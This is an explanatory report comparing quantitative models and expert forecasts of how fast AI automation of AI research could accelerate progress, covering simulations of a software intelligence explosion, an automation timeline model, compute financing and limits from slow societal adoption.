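Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, covers the opposite case, in which AI does all the research and the supply of chips never grows. The simulation starts when a laboratory can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900, but research speeds up far less because compute for experiments stays the same.

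Three assumptions drive the results.

| Assumption | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2x | 8x | 32x |
| Returns to research | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

A survey of five AI researchers implied an initial speed-up of 10x or 28x, depending on how the question was asked, and a simple economic model gave 15x. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

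The median for returns starts from an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. Adjustments like those behind Forethought's earlier range raise that figure to about 4 and then lower it to 1.2. These adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1.

Estimates of how far software can improve before reaching its limits are mostly guesswork. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first such AI takes 10²⁸ operations, while a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴. Matching human efficiency would therefore make software about 10,000 times more efficient, give or take a factor of 100. They add another four to ten factors of ten for better data and for learning methods that a brain can't use. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they count each factor of ten as a year of progress. In the simulation, returns fall steadily to zero as software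 nears the limit.

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 per cent chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of at least ten years' progress.

The assumption that matters most is the range they chose for the initial software speed-up. They also assume that software supplied half of past progress and compute the other half, so with no new chips, an eightfold speed-up in software brings four years of overall progress per year. If the initial pace held, with no further feedback and no limit, making three years of progress in one year would require a speed-up of at least sixfold. Under their range, the chance of that is 60 per cent.

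| Progress achieved | Chance from the initial speed-up alone | Chance in the full simulation |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth in one year | 60% | 57% |
| At least 10 years' worth in one year | 17% | 18% |
| At least 3 years' worth in four months | 21% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth in four months | 0% | 12% |

The initial speed-up therefore accounts for nearly all of the best-known result, three years of progress in one year. Feedback matters much more for the extreme outcomes. The close match for ten years of progress in one year is partly a coincidence, because two-thirds of those runs fit the ten years into four months, which no initial speed-up in the range could do without feedback. These runs also occur only if software is far from its limits.

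At the median values, feedback is weak. Each doubling of software at first raises the pace of progress by only about 3.5 per cent, and progress starts to slow once returns fall below one. A variant in which AI gradually speeds up research before taking it over raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 17 to 32 per cent, but it also assumes higher returns and more distant limits.

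The simulation also gives a rough idea of how long the surge would last. At four years of progress per year, software would cover the median distance to its limit, 11 years of progress, in under three years, though in practice it would slow down as it approached the limit. Even successful feedback on a fixed set of chips would therefore probably bring only a few years of very fast progress.

### When the two patterns mix

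Real laboratories will probably have both growing compute and growing help from AI. Kwa's model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) combines the two, using eight adjustable numbers. It simplifies the AI Futures Model, which has 33. One of those 33 sets whether each doubling of time horizon is easier than the last, and changing it can move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

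In Kwa's model, research output is

(L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ

L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so if AI can do 90 per cent of all tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as much human labour. The share f rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows, but never quite reaches 100 per cent. Compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029 and then more and more slowly.

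The median run passes 99 per cent automation around 2032, and by 2035 research output is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level. Most of that increase comes from compute. At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, α, the exponent on labour, is about 0.21. Raising the automated share from 50 to 99 per cent therefore multiplies effective human labour by 50 but research output by only 50^0.21, or about 2.3. This makes the forecast closer to a surge driven by limited inputs, with some feedback, than to self-sustaining acceleration. Kwa deliberately left out self-sustaining acceleration to be conservative.

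Kwa found that, unless somebody deliberately slows AI down or progress stalls, the date would fall after 2036 only if automation were slow and difficulty rose steeply. For progress to stall, compute and hiring would have to slow around 2030, with no breakthroughs in model design and no new way to use resources productively. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and puts little weight on the exact date. The model also can't be tested on earlier data, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

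Kwa's model assumed that AI was already multiplying research labour by 1.33 to 2 in January 2026. In July, he estimated that the multiplier at Anthropic was about 2.5. With the model's other inputs at their midpoints, a laboratory that started at 2 in January would have reached about 2.6 by July, so Anthropic is near the fast end of the model's range. Starting near that end instead of in the middle brings the 2032 date forward by only about half a year.

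In Kwa's model, the feedback continues through a compute slowdown because enough extra labour can always make up for missing compute. If labour can't replace experiments, the feedback fades, most of all in the model's fastest runs, where AI automates research by about 2030 and each human or AI researcher has much less compute than today.

Feedback can also extend the supply of inputs by helping to pay for them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised from investors for Anthropic's data centres and chips. When Anthropic announced the project in November 2025, its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. By May 2026, its annualised revenue was over $47 billion.

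Most of the lenders relied on guarantees from Google and Broadcom, which profit when Anthropic uses more of the chips they design. But some lent $4.5 billion for chips at 8.5 per cent interest without a guarantee, compared with 5.75 per cent on most of the guaranteed debt. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to limit leading laboratories. The Information's view that capital is scarce is compatible with this, because it comes from a report on a panel of executives at smaller cloud companies, and investors may lend to Anthropic on terms that those companies can't get.

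Companies can buy existing chips quickly, but new chip factories take years to build. If AI took over research in 2028 and the resulting revenue paid for a leading-edge factory, its first chips would arrive in 2032 or 2033. By then, a software surge at Forethought's median pace would already have slowed. Factories that companies start building now, in anticipation, could be ready in time. Edelman and Ho suggest that robots and AI-designed projects might shorten construction, but they consider this very speculative.

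### What forecasters expected

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, asked eight experts in forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in general forecasting contests) to estimate the chance of a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute. This meant that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters.

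Participants also gave odds assuming that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5 per cent. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether AI would become that capable. In trials by Kirgis and colleagues, agents failed at six-day open-ended projects, which suggests that AI had not reached that level by mid-2026.

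Even so, the original odds now look low. The question compares future progress with 2018 to 2024, when progress was slower than in the period METR used as its baseline for Anthropic. The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as they did before. If Anthropic has doubled that later pace, it is already moving more than three times as fast as the industry did before 2024. A threefold acceleration therefore no longer requires a large change from what METR measured, although the faster pace would have to last through 2027 and 2028, and the comparison treats index points as a measure of effective compute, which is only roughly true.

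Trend forecasts have also underestimated the speed of progress. METR's time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), extrapolated from o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes in December 2024. With a doubling every 218 days, models would pass 17 hours in the autumn of 2027 and reach one month in the autumn of 2029. They passed 17 hours about a year and a half early. The paper did forecast substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which fits METR's later findings at Anthropic fairly well.

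Superforecasters had underestimated AI before. In a discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, one contributor gives little weight to their 2022 estimates because their compute forecasts were "very wrong" and they had earned their reputations on short-term political questions.

Forecasts of a slowdown have been no more accurate so far, although the prediction that reinforcement learning's catch-up would end could still come true within the next year. Every forecast that missed underestimated progress, which is a reason to expect other milestones early as well. This is only weak evidence about 2028 and beyond, because none of these forecasts has yet been tested while compute growth was slowing.

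### From faster research to wider effects

The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about what acceleration would do to the world. METR asked them how likely four extreme events were, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18 per cent for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. A gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold acceleration, partly because the superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit its effects.

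Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) hold a version of this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how soon society feels the effects. In medicine, for example, AI may well find drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to protect patients. Kapoor and colleagues ask how institutions could speed up testing without giving up its purpose, and criticise people who treat such delays as either irrelevant or fixed.

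They also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it, which Kapoor had begun to do in the trials with Kirgis. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks.

Slow adoption would also weaken the economic loop, since laboratories need revenue from customers to buy the next round of chips. Anthropic's fivefold rise in revenue within about five months shows that adoption can be very fast in some industries. Much of the demand was for coding, where a company can start using a new model the day it comes out. AI laboratories can also do this, unlike hospitals and regulators, so research inside the laboratories could speed up long before most other work does.
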